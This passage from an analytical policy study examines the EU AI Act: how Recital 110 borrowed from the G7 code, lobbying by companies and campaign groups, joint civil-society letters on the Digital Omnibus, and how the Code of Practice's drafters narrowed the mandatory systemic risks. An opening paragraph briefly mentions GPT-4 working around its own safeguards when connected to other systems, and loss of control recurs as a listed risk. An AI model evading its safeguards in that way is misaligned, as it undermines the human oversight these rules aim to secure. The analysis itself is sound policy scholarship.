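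Kutterer doubts that dangers specific to the most advanced models are a sensible category. She looked at the risks OpenAI listed when it released GPT-4, including bias, disinformation, weapons and privacy, and found that developers had already seen most of them in smaller models. The one she identifies as newly observed is GPT-4's ability to work around its own safeguards when connected to other systems. A rule that covered only new dangers would leave out older ones that became systemic as more people used the models.

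### Recital 110 and the G7 code

*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) states that Recital 110, which gives examples of systemic risk, was "intentionally and almost entirely taken" from a voluntary code for AI developers that the G7 countries adopted. Laura Caroli had worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser, so she was in a position to know. But the article was part of a later campaign to make companies assess risks to human rights, and linking the recital to an international code that covers such risks helped its case.

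The comparison is easy to make. The left column summarises the risks listed under the first action in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*:

| G7 code | Recital 110 |
|---|---|
| Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including for non-state actors | The same, without non-state actors |
| Offensive cyber capabilities, which may also be useful for defence | The same, without the point about defence |
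| Risks to health or safety, including from models that use tools and control physical systems | Use of tools and control of physical systems |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | The same |
| Bias, discrimination and breaches of the law, including on data protection | Bias and discrimination |
| Threats to democratic values and human rights, including through disinformation or harm to privacy | Disinformation or harm to privacy that threatens those values and rights |
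| A chain reaction that affects a whole city, field of activity or community | The same |
| *No equivalent in the list* | Deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control |

Legislators clearly copied the list, since they kept its mistakes, such as "design acquisition" without a comma and the phrase "an entire domain activity". But "almost entirely" is an exaggeration, because the first two sentences of the recital, about two-fifths of its length, have no counterpart in the G7's list. They cover broad effects, such as major accidents, and factors that influence systemic risk, including the model's fairness.

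The item on control, which is closest to the safety camp's main worry, matches the wording of a sentence in the Bletchley Declaration and also isn't from the G7 code. Governments signed the declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023. AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) dates the G7 code to 30 October, so negotiators seem to have combined two diplomatic texts that were only a few weeks old.

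This made political sense because France, Germany and Italy, which resisted binding rules in November, had just endorsed most of this list of dangers as voluntary G7 guidance and would have found it awkward to dispute. Reuters lists all three, and the EU itself, among the participants in the G7 process. The G7 had already listed bias alongside biological weapons, so Brussels negotiators didn't have to work out that combination themselves. Recital 110 is therefore weak evidence that the ethics and safety camps in Brussels had reached an understanding.

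Borrowing from the G7 also slightly weakened the protection of rights. The G7 listed breaches of data protection law as a separate risk, whereas the recital mentions harm to privacy only together with threats to democratic values and human rights. A leak of personal data therefore fits the recital's wording less easily.

### Who the tier was for

Duties on models were older than the systemic-risk tier, and Parliament had designed its version of them partly to protect fundamental rights. The tier's computing threshold and its item on control do suggest a safety measure added to a rights law, but the original Act wasn't purely a rights law. Gstrein and colleagues call the final text a hybrid, mostly about product safety and standards, and describe how Parliament tried to move it towards fundamental rights during 2023.

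Fairness to smaller firms explains another part of the chapter. In November 2023 the Spanish presidency wrote that the Council and Parliament had both wanted to share responsibilities in the value chain "more fairly" and seemed to be motivated by the same concerns. This aim explains well why every model provider must give information to the companies that build on its model, but not why a laboratory must report serious incidents to the AI Office or protect its most advanced model from theft.

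Wang thinks the wish to protect European developers was the decisive influence. In 2023 members of Parliament registered 287 meetings about the Act, two-thirds of them with companies and trade associations. Google and Microsoft were among the companies with the most meetings, while Mistral had only three. Yet Parliament resisted the American companies in June, and the major concessions came after Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha lobbied their own governments. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with members of the German government between June and November. Mistral's head of public affairs, Cédric O, was a former French minister for digital affairs who owned shares in the company.

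Wang tests whether the start-ups succeeded because they had better access, used different arguments or provided more credible information. Their arguments were much the same as those of the American companies, mainly that strict rules would make Europe less competitive. Governments may have found the start-ups more credible, but Wang attributes this more to their status as European champions than to technical expertise. That leaves access at home as the strongest explanation.

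The timing fits, since Mistral was founded in April 2023 and France opposed binding rules by that November, though its presidency had brought general-purpose AI into the Act in 2022. But a presidency drafts compromises for all governments, so the 2022 text may never have reflected France's preference. Wang also probably underestimates the American companies' influence. In October 2023 Microsoft recommended using computing power to separate ordinary foundation models from "advanced" ones, which would face stricter duties. It also accepted duties to document models. The December deal looks much like Microsoft's proposal.

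Protecting European start-ups also can't explain why the idea of a tier appeared in October, before the three governments' revolt, or why negotiators then lowered the threshold. Wang notes, though, that even the lower threshold of 10²⁵ probably covered only GPT-4 at the time. The tier suited safety researchers, who worried most about the strongest models, and companies that wanted everyone else left alone. It also let Parliament say that it had kept binding rules. Because all of these groups had reasons to support the tier, its adoption is weak evidence of whose concerns came first.

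### What the closed talks leave out

The Spanish presidency's notes were for limited distribution, so Kutterer had to rely on a draft of 7 December leaked by the French news outlet Contexte. The notes record the questions the presidency asked governments, such as how flexible they could be on open-source models, but not the answers. They also describe Parliament as a single negotiator, which hides differences between parties. Kutterer mentions that the parties disagreed over the foundation-model duties.

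Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, but the final votes don't fill the gap because members were voting on the whole law and had little chance to reopen one chapter. Bareis argues that secrecy favours companies, because only well-connected lobbyists can follow a trilogue closely enough to intervene. That is plausible, and it also means the best-documented lobbying may not have been the most effective.

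Any concessions traded between chapters would be even harder to find. The October note put foundation models on the same agenda as the bans on AI uses, where Parliament and the governments disagreed mainly over police powers. Parliament wanted to ban real-time facial recognition in public places without exception, while the governments wanted broader exceptions than the Commission had proposed. The presidency suggested that Parliament give up some of its extra bans in return for more safeguards and narrower exceptions, such as letting police use the technology for 16 types of serious crime instead of 32.

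The rules on general-purpose models and the limits on police use of AI were both still unsettled when the last negotiating session began. Parliament's negotiators may have accepted weaker limits on the police to keep binding rules on models, or weaker rules on models to save some of the bans. Either trade would have meant ranking one set of risks above the other, but the published drafts don't show whether one took place.

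## Campaign alliances and quarrels over the AI Act

Trilogue negotiators bargained in private, but the organisations lobbying them published letters, position papers and press statements. These documents are good evidence of what each group asked for and whom it was willing to sign with, but weaker evidence of motive, because lobbyists pick the arguments most likely to persuade a particular official.

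### Two campaigns for duties on general-purpose AI

The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter, had pressed the EU to regulate general-purpose AI since the Commission published its proposal in 2021. In the *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) recalls the institute's warning in Wired that excluding such systems would "allow increasingly transformative technologies to evade regulatory scrutiny". When the French presidency proposed in May 2022 to include them, Jones announced that France had backed one of the institute's main positions.

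The institute had just held a workshop on the subject for parliamentary assistants with Lilian Edwards, a professor then working with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society. France said it wanted to share responsibilities fairly, and the workshop doesn't show that the institute persuaded it. But the institute was already working with people outside the safety camp and using some of their arguments. Jones pointed to gender and racial bias in large models, and hoped regulation would both reduce current risks and create a culture of safety as systems became more powerful.

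In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, some of the institute's critics made much the same demand. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now, which studies the power of technology companies, wrote a policy brief with Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla and several others. According to the Mozilla Foundation, 57 institutions and individuals signed in support. The foundation's president, Mark Surman, cited Gebru's view that people should focus on regulation "rather than being distracted by hype".

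Kak and her co-authors argued, in the AI Now Institute's summary, that companies building products on a general-purpose model can't effectively reduce the risks that come from the model. If a model associates Muslims with violence, for example, a firm that builds a hiring tool on it may notice the problem but can't change the training data. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) cites research that found this association in language models. The paper, written in July 2023, set out the Future of Life Institute's demands for the trilogues.

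| | Future of Life Institute, July 2023 | AI Now, Distributed AI Research Institute and Mozilla, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of general-purpose AI | Broad, combining the Council's and Parliament's texts | Broad, modelled on the Council's text |
| Who should have duties | Mainly the original developers | The original developers too, throughout the product's life |
| Developers that rule out high-risk uses in their instructions | No exemption | No exemption |
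| Testing | Compulsory outside audits before release | No narrow methods written into law; wide consultation on better ones |
| Checks on customers | Developers monitor who uses their systems and for what | Not among the main demands |
| Grounds | Bias, disinformation, threats to elections, and chemical, biological and cyber weapons | Wide-ranging harms that models have already caused |
| Opponents | Large, mostly American AI companies | Large AI companies |

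The two campaigns agreed on specific points. Both objected to the Council's exemption for developers that ruled out high-risk uses, because it would leave smaller companies responsible for flaws they could not fix. Brakel and Uuk also adopted the EU's vocabulary, writing that solid regulation could help European developers build "a global brand for trustworthy AI".

Hanna, Brakel and Uuk all wanted a broad definition, but they worried about different omissions. Hanna feared that the law would cover only relatively new kinds of AI. Brakel and Uuk feared that legislators would write it around ChatGPT and miss later systems that could plan far ahead or act in the world, for instance by making dangerous chemicals.

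They disagreed more clearly about testing. Brakel and Uuk wanted accredited auditors to certify each general-purpose system before release, using benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, unethical behaviour and risks to society. Kak and her co-authors warned that narrow evaluation methods could become a box-ticking exercise. For example, a model might pass a test for bias in English job applications and still discriminate in Polish ones. Brakel and Uuk's wide range of benchmarks partly answered this objection, but somebody would still have had to decide which tests a model must pass.

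Neither campaign got everything it wanted. The final Act covers general-purpose models regardless of their makers' instructions, although a supplier that gives clear instructions can still avoid having to help a customer that builds a high-risk system. The Act doesn't require outside audits of every general-purpose model, or the customer checks that the Future of Life Institute asked for.

The systemic-risk tier that legislators adopted in December was not simply taken from the safety camp's published programme, since it wasn't in the institute's July paper either. Brakel and Uuk argued against dividing general-purpose systems into classes with different burdens, because companies might change how they sold a system to get into the lighter class. They were criticising Parliament's separate category for foundation models, though, and may have preferred a division by capability.

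Both sides wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI, and they campaigned for this separately. They could agree without either changing its mind about the other, because at that stage nobody had to decide which of the technology's dangers an inspector should look at first.

### Unease about the Future of Life Institute

Politico reported on the institute's work in Brussels in late 2022, before the pause letter. According to NEWS.am's account of the article, some people worried that the institute's interest in unlikely threats could distract from more pressing issues. The article also mentioned the institute's links to effective altruism and to Elon Musk, its best-known backer, who had just taken over Twitter and begun mass layoffs.

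However, the account doesn't name anyone who raised the worry about distraction, and the one official it quotes on the institute was mostly positive. Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser, found its staff pragmatic and knowledgeable about law and technology, though sometimes too worried about the technology. Most people agreed that the team of three had been effective and had won arguments against Google and Microsoft.

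It also campaigned on manipulation. The Commission had proposed to ban only "subliminal" techniques, and Mark Brakel thought this left loopholes. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, pushed for a broader ban. The final Article 5 also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A rights organisation could easily have made the same demand, since the ban protects people's freedom to decide for themselves.

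The institute has described its aims differently to different audiences. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session for effective altruists, its EU team said its first priority in Europe was reducing "the (existential) risk" of increasingly powerful AI. In Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, the first priority is promoting the "beneficial development" of AI. Regulating autonomous weapons is second in both. The newsletter's description also mentions "large-scale, extreme risks", so the institute is hardly concealing its concern. But the difference suggests that the passages on bias in the institute's papers are a poor guide to how much it cares about bias compared with extinction.

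The fullest statement of the opposing view from a European rights group is *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for AlgorithmWatch that dates from August 2025 or later. They name the Future of Life Institute among the influential organisations in AI policy. They criticise longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions, and especially its use of expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability.

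A hypothetical calculation shows what they object to. Suppose that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, and that a policy would lower the probability of extinction by one in a million. On average it would save:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives

That is 10 billion, more than the number of people alive today, so no anti-discrimination policy could match it. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method. They add that the probabilities are only expert opinions about something that has never happened, and that the method doesn't allow for rights that nobody may trade away. They also think longtermists neglect more complicated routes to disaster. For example, human rights violations might weaken democracy until governments could no longer cooperate against an existential threat.

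The objection is strong against anyone who reasons this way, but people can worry about catastrophe without counting future generations. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same policy saves 8,000 lives on average, which a government could sensibly weigh against the benefits of repairing a biased welfare system. Brakel and Uuk's paper doesn't argue from future generations. Müller and Spielkamp therefore have a good case against a philosophy that some supporters of the safety camp hold, but a weaker one against what the Future of Life Institute asked the EU to do in 2023.

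Their complaint is also about money. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has given to AI safety research. Rights groups depend on donors too. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe* (2023) reported that more organisations had joined the field since 2020. But in an April 2026 letter to the AI Office, published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026), rights groups and academics described their funding as constrained and uncertain. A wealthier rival working on the same subject is a practical problem for a small organisation, even if the two agree about the law.

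### Benifei on existential risk

Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, led Parliament's negotiations on the Act with Tudorache. *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'* (Vanham and Gordon, July 2023) reports his answer when Vanham asked whether he shared Sam Altman's fear of extinction. Benifei said that existential risks existed and that people should neither underestimate nor "over-debate" them. When pressed, he said he didn't appreciate the debate if it distracted from what consumers were facing. "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios," he added. His examples of what the law would address included biometric surveillance, predictive policing, defamatory deepfakes and discrimination in hiring.

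This is the distraction argument, made midway through the trilogues by one of the negotiators. Five months later, the same negotiations produced the systemic-risk tier.

In late February 2026, Benifei attended a meeting at the European Parliament where the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of a "trajectory towards a loss of control". PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, also spoke. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports that Benifei reiterated that loss of control was a real threat and said, "We need to deal with the risk." He also talked about job losses.

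He had probably changed his emphasis more than his opinion, since he had already accepted in 2023 that the risks existed. AI had also become far more capable, so "today" covered more than it had when he gave the interview. PauseAI had an obvious interest in presenting him as a convert, and its account quotes only one short sentence from him on the subject. He may also have stressed different things to a business magazine and then to campaigners against superintelligence without changing his priorities.

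People within the EU institutions also disagreed about existential risk, as the campaign groups did. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which is hostile to the law, reports that Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, complained that the arrival of ChatGPT had created enormous time pressure and fuelled "apocalyptic scenarios". The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had repeated the warning about human extinction in her 2023 State of the Union speech.

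### Industry as a common opponent

Both 2023 campaigns named large technology companies as their opponents. Much of the published material on those companies' lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence. Its February 2023 report, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), accused the companies of a "covert defanging" of the Act. PYMNTS reports that Meta said it was in touch with member states about the Act, but that no data on lobby meetings with the Council were available. Wang's count of lobby meetings covers only members of Parliament, and nobody can make the same count for governments, although the most important concessions of 2023 came from them.

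European companies campaigned too. In an open letter, 150 of them warned that the Act would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness, according to the Social Europe article on lobbying, which also comes from Corporate Europe Observatory. The letter's initiators were Cédric O of Mistral, the chair of Airbus and a founding partner of a venture capital fund.

Corporate Europe Observatory based its case for regulating general-purpose models on present harms and corporate power. Its article *Byte by byte* (2023) begins with biased algorithms that led to false accusations of benefit fraud against thousands of people in the Netherlands and elsewhere. This is a better argument for the high-risk rules than for duties on models, because officials didn't need a general-purpose model to make those accusations. The article also borrows a line from AI Now, "There is no AI without Big Tech", and emphasises that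 few companies can afford to develop general-purpose models. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a later investigation with the German group LobbyControl, concluded that large companies had also weakened the Code of Practice.

Corporate Europe Observatory takes part in these disputes and signed several of the letters on the Digital Omnibus, but companies' own statements support its basic claim that they resisted both kinds of rules. In November 2025, the technology lobby CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the proposed delay to the high-risk rules. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reports that CCIA also complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise the "outdated" computing threshold for systemic risk. A higher threshold would put fewer models in the systemic-risk tier, so CCIA was asking for less regulation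 in the areas that concerned both camps.

Manufacturers were more interested in AI inside products. In the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), published by the machine-tool industry association CECIMO, companies asked legislators to remove unnecessary burdens and cited an estimate that regulation costs the EU economy around €500 billion a year. That estimate covers regulation in general, not the AI Act specifically.

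### Joint letters on the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus was a good opportunity for rights and safety groups to sign letters together, if they had a common opponent. But few of the six letters examined here, five about the Omnibus and one about the Act's implementation, have signatures from both. All six date from 2025 and 2026. For each letter, the table shows which of four groups concerned with advanced AI signed: the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI, and the think tanks The Future Society and Pour Demain. The last two fit the "safety" label more loosely.

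| Date | Main demand | Signatories | Safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | Don't delay or reopen the AI Act | 43 organisations, 9 individuals | The Future Society |
| 13 November 2025 | Stop reopening the EU's digital laws | 127 at launch, later 133 | None |
| February 2026 | Keep the public register of systems that providers exempt from the high-risk rules | 52 organisations, 8 individuals | None |
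| 8 April 2026 | Keep AI in products such as medical devices and toys fully under the Act | 32 organisations, 2 individuals | Pour Demain |
| 15 April 2026 | Reject the Omnibus | 41 organisations | None |
| 29 April 2026 | Set up the Advisory Forum, through which outside groups are to advise on the Act | 30 organisations, 5 individuals | None |

The four groups gave two of a possible 24 signatures across the six letters. Six organisations signed every letter: Access Now, Bits of Freedom, Danes je nov dan, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Politiscope, and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. The letters therefore come largely from one established network and are not independent signs of where civil society stood.

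The two letters that groups from both camps signed required little compromise. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which The Future Society signed, defended the whole Act, including the chapters each camp cared about most. Its arguments were mainly about fundamental rights and consumer protection.

Pour Demain, EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC all signed the *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a letter about product safety published by HOPE, the European hospital federation. Doctors' and hospital associations also signed it, as did TÜV Verband and other representatives of the companies that test and certify products. These companies had a commercial interest in keeping the Act's checks, so the division between industry and its critics was not entirely neat.

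A week later, a group of organisations asked legislators to reject the Omnibus altogether, partly because it weakened the powers of equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights (EDRi, 2026). No safety group joined them, and none had signed the November letter, which EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025) reproduces with its 133 names. But that letter also covered data protection, online tracking and environmental impact, so a group that worked only on AI had an ordinary reason not to sign.

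The February letter had the narrower aim of saving the registration duty for exempted systems. The Commission wanted to abolish this duty and estimated that doing so would save a company €100 on average, or about two and a half hours of work, according to CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard*. Zeerak Talat, a co-author of the April 2023 brief, signed the letter. The campaign partly succeeded, as the final law keeps the register but requires less information in it.

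A missing signature doesn't mean that a safety group disagreed, because the letters don't show who was invited to sign. The Future of Life Institute opposed deregulation. Risto Uuk, its head of EU policy, had argued against it in Fortune in May 2025, in an article written with an investor (Uuk and Tamkivi's *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*). The Omnibus also mostly affected the high-risk rules, so the institute had less at stake than the rights groups. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis by nine rights groups after the deal, criticises the changes on high-risk systems, machinery, transparency and sensitive data but doesn't mention general-purpose models.

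Replies to public consultations would be better evidence on this point than joint letters, since each organisation writes its own reply and need not agree on a text with forty others. Joint letters can also fail to show existing agreement. For example, the letter of 29 April asked the AI Office to set up the Advisory Forum, seven months after applications had closed. Brakel and Uuk had asked in 2023 for regular dialogue between the Office, developers and civil society. In spring 2026, Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain called for a stronger Advisory Forum in an article about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

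The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarised Farrell's article and the rights groups' letter one after the other. Lilian Edwards, who had run the 2022 workshop with the institute, had signed the letter, but neither the institute nor Pour Demain had.

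## Which risks the Code of Practice made mandatory

Legislators could mention bias and biological weapons in the same recital of the AI Act without deciding which of them a company had to examine. The Code of Practice's drafters had to decide, because the Code lists the systemic risks that every signatory must assess. They published four versions of the list in eight months, while the legal definition of systemic risk stayed the same. If the phrase "trustworthy AI" had only hidden the dispute between ethics and safety, the dispute should have resurfaced while they drafted the list.

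The AI Office chose independent experts to lead the drafting. Nine of them, led by chairs Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, wrote the part on safety and security. Bengio is a computer scientist who has warned about losing control of AI, and Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The chairs also held separate workshops for model providers.

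The drafters' use of the word "trustworthy" is a poor guide to what they required. The initial consultation was about a code for "Trustworthy GPAI" (general-purpose AI). The first draft kept the word in its preamble, echoing Article 1 of the Act, although *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024), from the Dutch advocacy organisation ALLAI, complained that it had vanished. One of that draft's guiding principles was to support the "AI safety ecosystem". By the March 2025 draft, the drafters had changed this to an ecosystem for "safe, human centric and trustworthy AI", but in the same draft they took discrimination off the compulsory list.

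### The four lists

The table compares the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the third draft, and the final chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. "Always" means every signatory had to treat the risk as systemic.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | Final, July 2025 |
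|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| Cyber offence | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| Loss of control | Always | Always, as "loss of human oversight" | Always | Always |
| AI that automates AI research | Always | Always, under loss of human oversight | Always, under loss of control | Always, under loss of control |
| Manipulation | Always | Always | Always | Always |
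| Discrimination | Always, if large-scale and illegal | Always, if large-scale and illegal | For "potential consideration" | An example to draw on |
| Privacy | Providers may add it | Providers must consider it | For "potential consideration" | An example to draw on |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Providers must consider it | For "potential consideration" | An example to draw on |
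| Major accidents | Providers may add it | Providers must consider it | For "potential consideration" | An example to draw on |
| **Compulsory headings** | **6** | **5** | **4** | **4** |

The draft Code already had two tiers of risk in November 2024, when the chairs separated the risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic from further ones that they "may identify". Bertuzzi (2025) reports that the Act's negotiators objected to a hierarchy of risks "introduced in the third iteration", but that draft, from March 2025, kept both tiers and moved discrimination from the upper one to the lower.

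The number of compulsory headings fell from six to five only because the drafters merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight. Discrimination is the only heading they removed altogether. They also narrowed manipulation, which in the first version covered disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". By March it was mainly about distorting people's behaviour so that they make harmful decisions. The final text widened it again to cover people's beliefs and mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

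### How discrimination lost its place

Rights advocates were unhappy with the list even while discrimination was still on it. In comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, argued that the drafters should drop the conditions that discrimination be "large-scale" and "illegal" (CDT, 2024). Protecting minorities is the main purpose of the right against discrimination, and a company that looked only for large-scale harm might neglect the smallest minorities. A model that treated Maltese speakers badly, for example, might never affect enough people to count. CDT also thought it unclear how existing discrimination law applied to these models, so a company might not know what was illegal.

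The drafters kept both conditions in December and added more limits. The risk now had to come from a model's "propensities", meaning its tendencies rather than its abilities, and intentional misuse no longer counted. Their examples were models that many organisations use for high-stakes automated decisions, and models that pass discriminatory patterns on to the products built on them. The second example would cover a biased model used in hundreds of hiring tools.

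The same draft offers the best evidence that the law did not force the drafters to remove discrimination. They listed the considerations they had used to choose the compulsory risks, and the first was that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. In December they apparently thought that discrimination passed this test. Three months later, although the legal definition had not changed, they removed discrimination and explained that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks that pass the test.

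In the December draft, though, discrimination was the only compulsory risk that the drafters defined purely by a model's propensities, and that definition fits awkwardly with a legal test about capabilities. The AI Office had also added a note that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines, because the definition of systemic risk applies to every provider, not only those that sign the Code.

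Critics called the new status of discrimination "optional" or "voluntary", which was nearly right. Under the main text of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories "shall" select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, provided it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. In an explanatory box, however, the chairs described these as risks that providers "may choose" to assess. The chairs had also just judged discrimination not specific enough for the compulsory list, so a provider would have had little reason to conclude otherwise.

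The demotion mattered because signatories had to define measurable levels of danger only for compulsory risks. For each of these risks, they had to include at least one level that they considered unacceptable. The chairs gave the example of a model that can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT described the requirement as effectively making companies set red lines, and regretted that none would apply to fundamental rights. Outside assessors would examine only the risks that the provider had selected, so they had no duty to point out if discrimination was missing.

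### Two readings of the law

The drafters and their critics emphasised different parts of the Act's definition of systemic risk. The definition requires such a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, but it also mentions reach and fundamental rights.

In a statement on the final text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code wrote that the "core component" of the definition of systemic risk is that a risk be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The four compulsory risks are the ones they thought clearly met this condition. Discrimination meets it less clearly, because much simpler software can also discriminate.

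They applied the same narrow reading to which companies the rules should cover. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and they worried that hundreds of models would soon exceed the Act's computing threshold without being among the most advanced. They asked the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties concern only risks specific to the frontier. This reading would relieve companies whose models had fallen behind of those duties, as well as removing discrimination from the mandatory risks.

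CDT thought the drafters were applying the capability test twice. A model enters the systemic-risk tier because it is very capable, and the drafters then asked whether each of its risks came from those capabilities. On CDT's reading, a provider with a model in the tier should assess all the large-scale harm the model could cause. Much of that harm comes from reach, because so many companies build on the same few models.

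CDT found support for this elsewhere in the Act. Recital 110 lists harmful bias and discrimination, and describes systemic risk as increasing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Article 56 requires the Code to take international approaches into account, and the 2025 International AI Safety Report treats privacy as a systemic risk. Providers must also report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It would be strange to require companies to report such breaches without requiring them to look for the risk first.

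CDT also argued that discrimination meets even the drafters' test. It cited research on prejudice against African-American English, in which larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against it. This shows that bias can get worse as models grow, but not that it is specific to the most advanced models, since smaller ones had it too. In the final Code, being specific to high-impact capabilities is an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk, while increasing with capabilities is only a "contributing" one.

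The Act's negotiators joined the dispute on 25 March 2025 with a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology (Benifei and Artigas, 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*). Benifei and other members of Parliament who had negotiated the law signed it with Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Spanish presidency, so the letter had support from both sides of the 2023 trilogues. Its central claim was that risks to fundamental rights and democracy "are systemic risks" that the most important providers must assess (Meyer, 2025, *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). The signatories wrote that making this assessment voluntary "was never the intention", and asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

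The negotiators knew better than anyone what they had meant to agree. They added fundamental rights to the definition of systemic risk in the last days before the December 2023 deal, presumably intending the addition to have some effect. But they also agreed to the word "specific" in that definition, and a court would give more weight to the text than to their recollections 15 months later.

The wording of the definition favors the drafters' reading. That reading also gives the mention of fundamental rights a purpose, because it covers cases in which an advanced capability, such as persuasion, harms those rights. It is harder to reconcile with Recital 110, where legislators listed bias as an example without indicating that it would rarely count as a systemic risk. Both passages better fit a middle reading that treats discrimination as a systemic risk when the discrimination depends on capabilities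 that only the most advanced models have. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

### Whether other laws fill the gap

The chairs gave a further reason in the third draft. They called the risks they had removed serious, but thought that other laws dealt with them better, and named the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the EU's data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT went through these and found gaps in each:

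- **The AI Act's rules on systems** mostly protect rights when a system has a high-risk use. A general chatbot that gave women worse career advice would probably fall outside them.
- **Data protection law** covers a model only if the model contains personal data, which authorities decide case by case.
- **The Digital Services Act** requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A laboratory that doesn't run one has no such duty.
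- **The Digital Markets Act** applies to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and doesn't require them to assess risks to rights.

CDT probably overstated one of these gaps. It argued that the company behind a high-risk system has no duty to address bias that comes from the underlying model, because redesigning the system wouldn't change the model. But the company can often test and correct the system's results, or switch to a different model. The more convincing objection is that hundreds of companies would each have to find and patch a flaw that the laboratory that built the model could fix once.

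The chairs' reason would also apply to risks that the Code kept. Other laws already forbid people to hack computers or make biological weapons, but nobody treated those laws as a reason to drop these risks from the Code. Those laws bind the attacker, just as discrimination law mostly binds the employer. In both cases, the Code was supposed to add a duty for the company that makes the model.

Sixteen organisations and individuals, including CDT, argued in a second letter to Virkkunen, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that the Act requires model providers to assess systemic risks whatever duties other companies have. The letter quotes an explanatory document in which the chairs said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that nearly all of those frameworks ignored human rights.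 They also feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure" to shrink the Code so that more companies would sign it.

### The procedure in the final text

The drafters gave some ground. After the negotiators' letter, Schaake told Meyer that she and her colleagues looked forward to engaging with everyone involved, and the final text no longer leaves rights for "potential consideration". Before releasing a model, a signatory must now:

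1. Compile a list of risks that the model could create and that could be systemic. The list has to build on five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The company must draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and sexual abuse images.
2. Check each risk on the list against the Act's definition of systemic risk. Other features also count in favour, such as growing with the model's reach or being hard to reverse.
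3. Decide which of these risks are systemic.
4. Add the four specified risks, whatever the analysis showed: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

For each risk that remains, the company develops scenarios of how it might cause harm, gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates the danger. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

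The drafters also added fundamental rights to the Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk, which now includes "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" and a disregard for those rights. They made reach, which CDT had stressed, one of the contributing characteristics. Companies must assess some harms to rights, because the mandatory risk of harmful manipulation includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics. A company would have to examine whether its model could be used to target members of a religious minority with tailored deception, but not necessarily whether it ranked their job applications lower.

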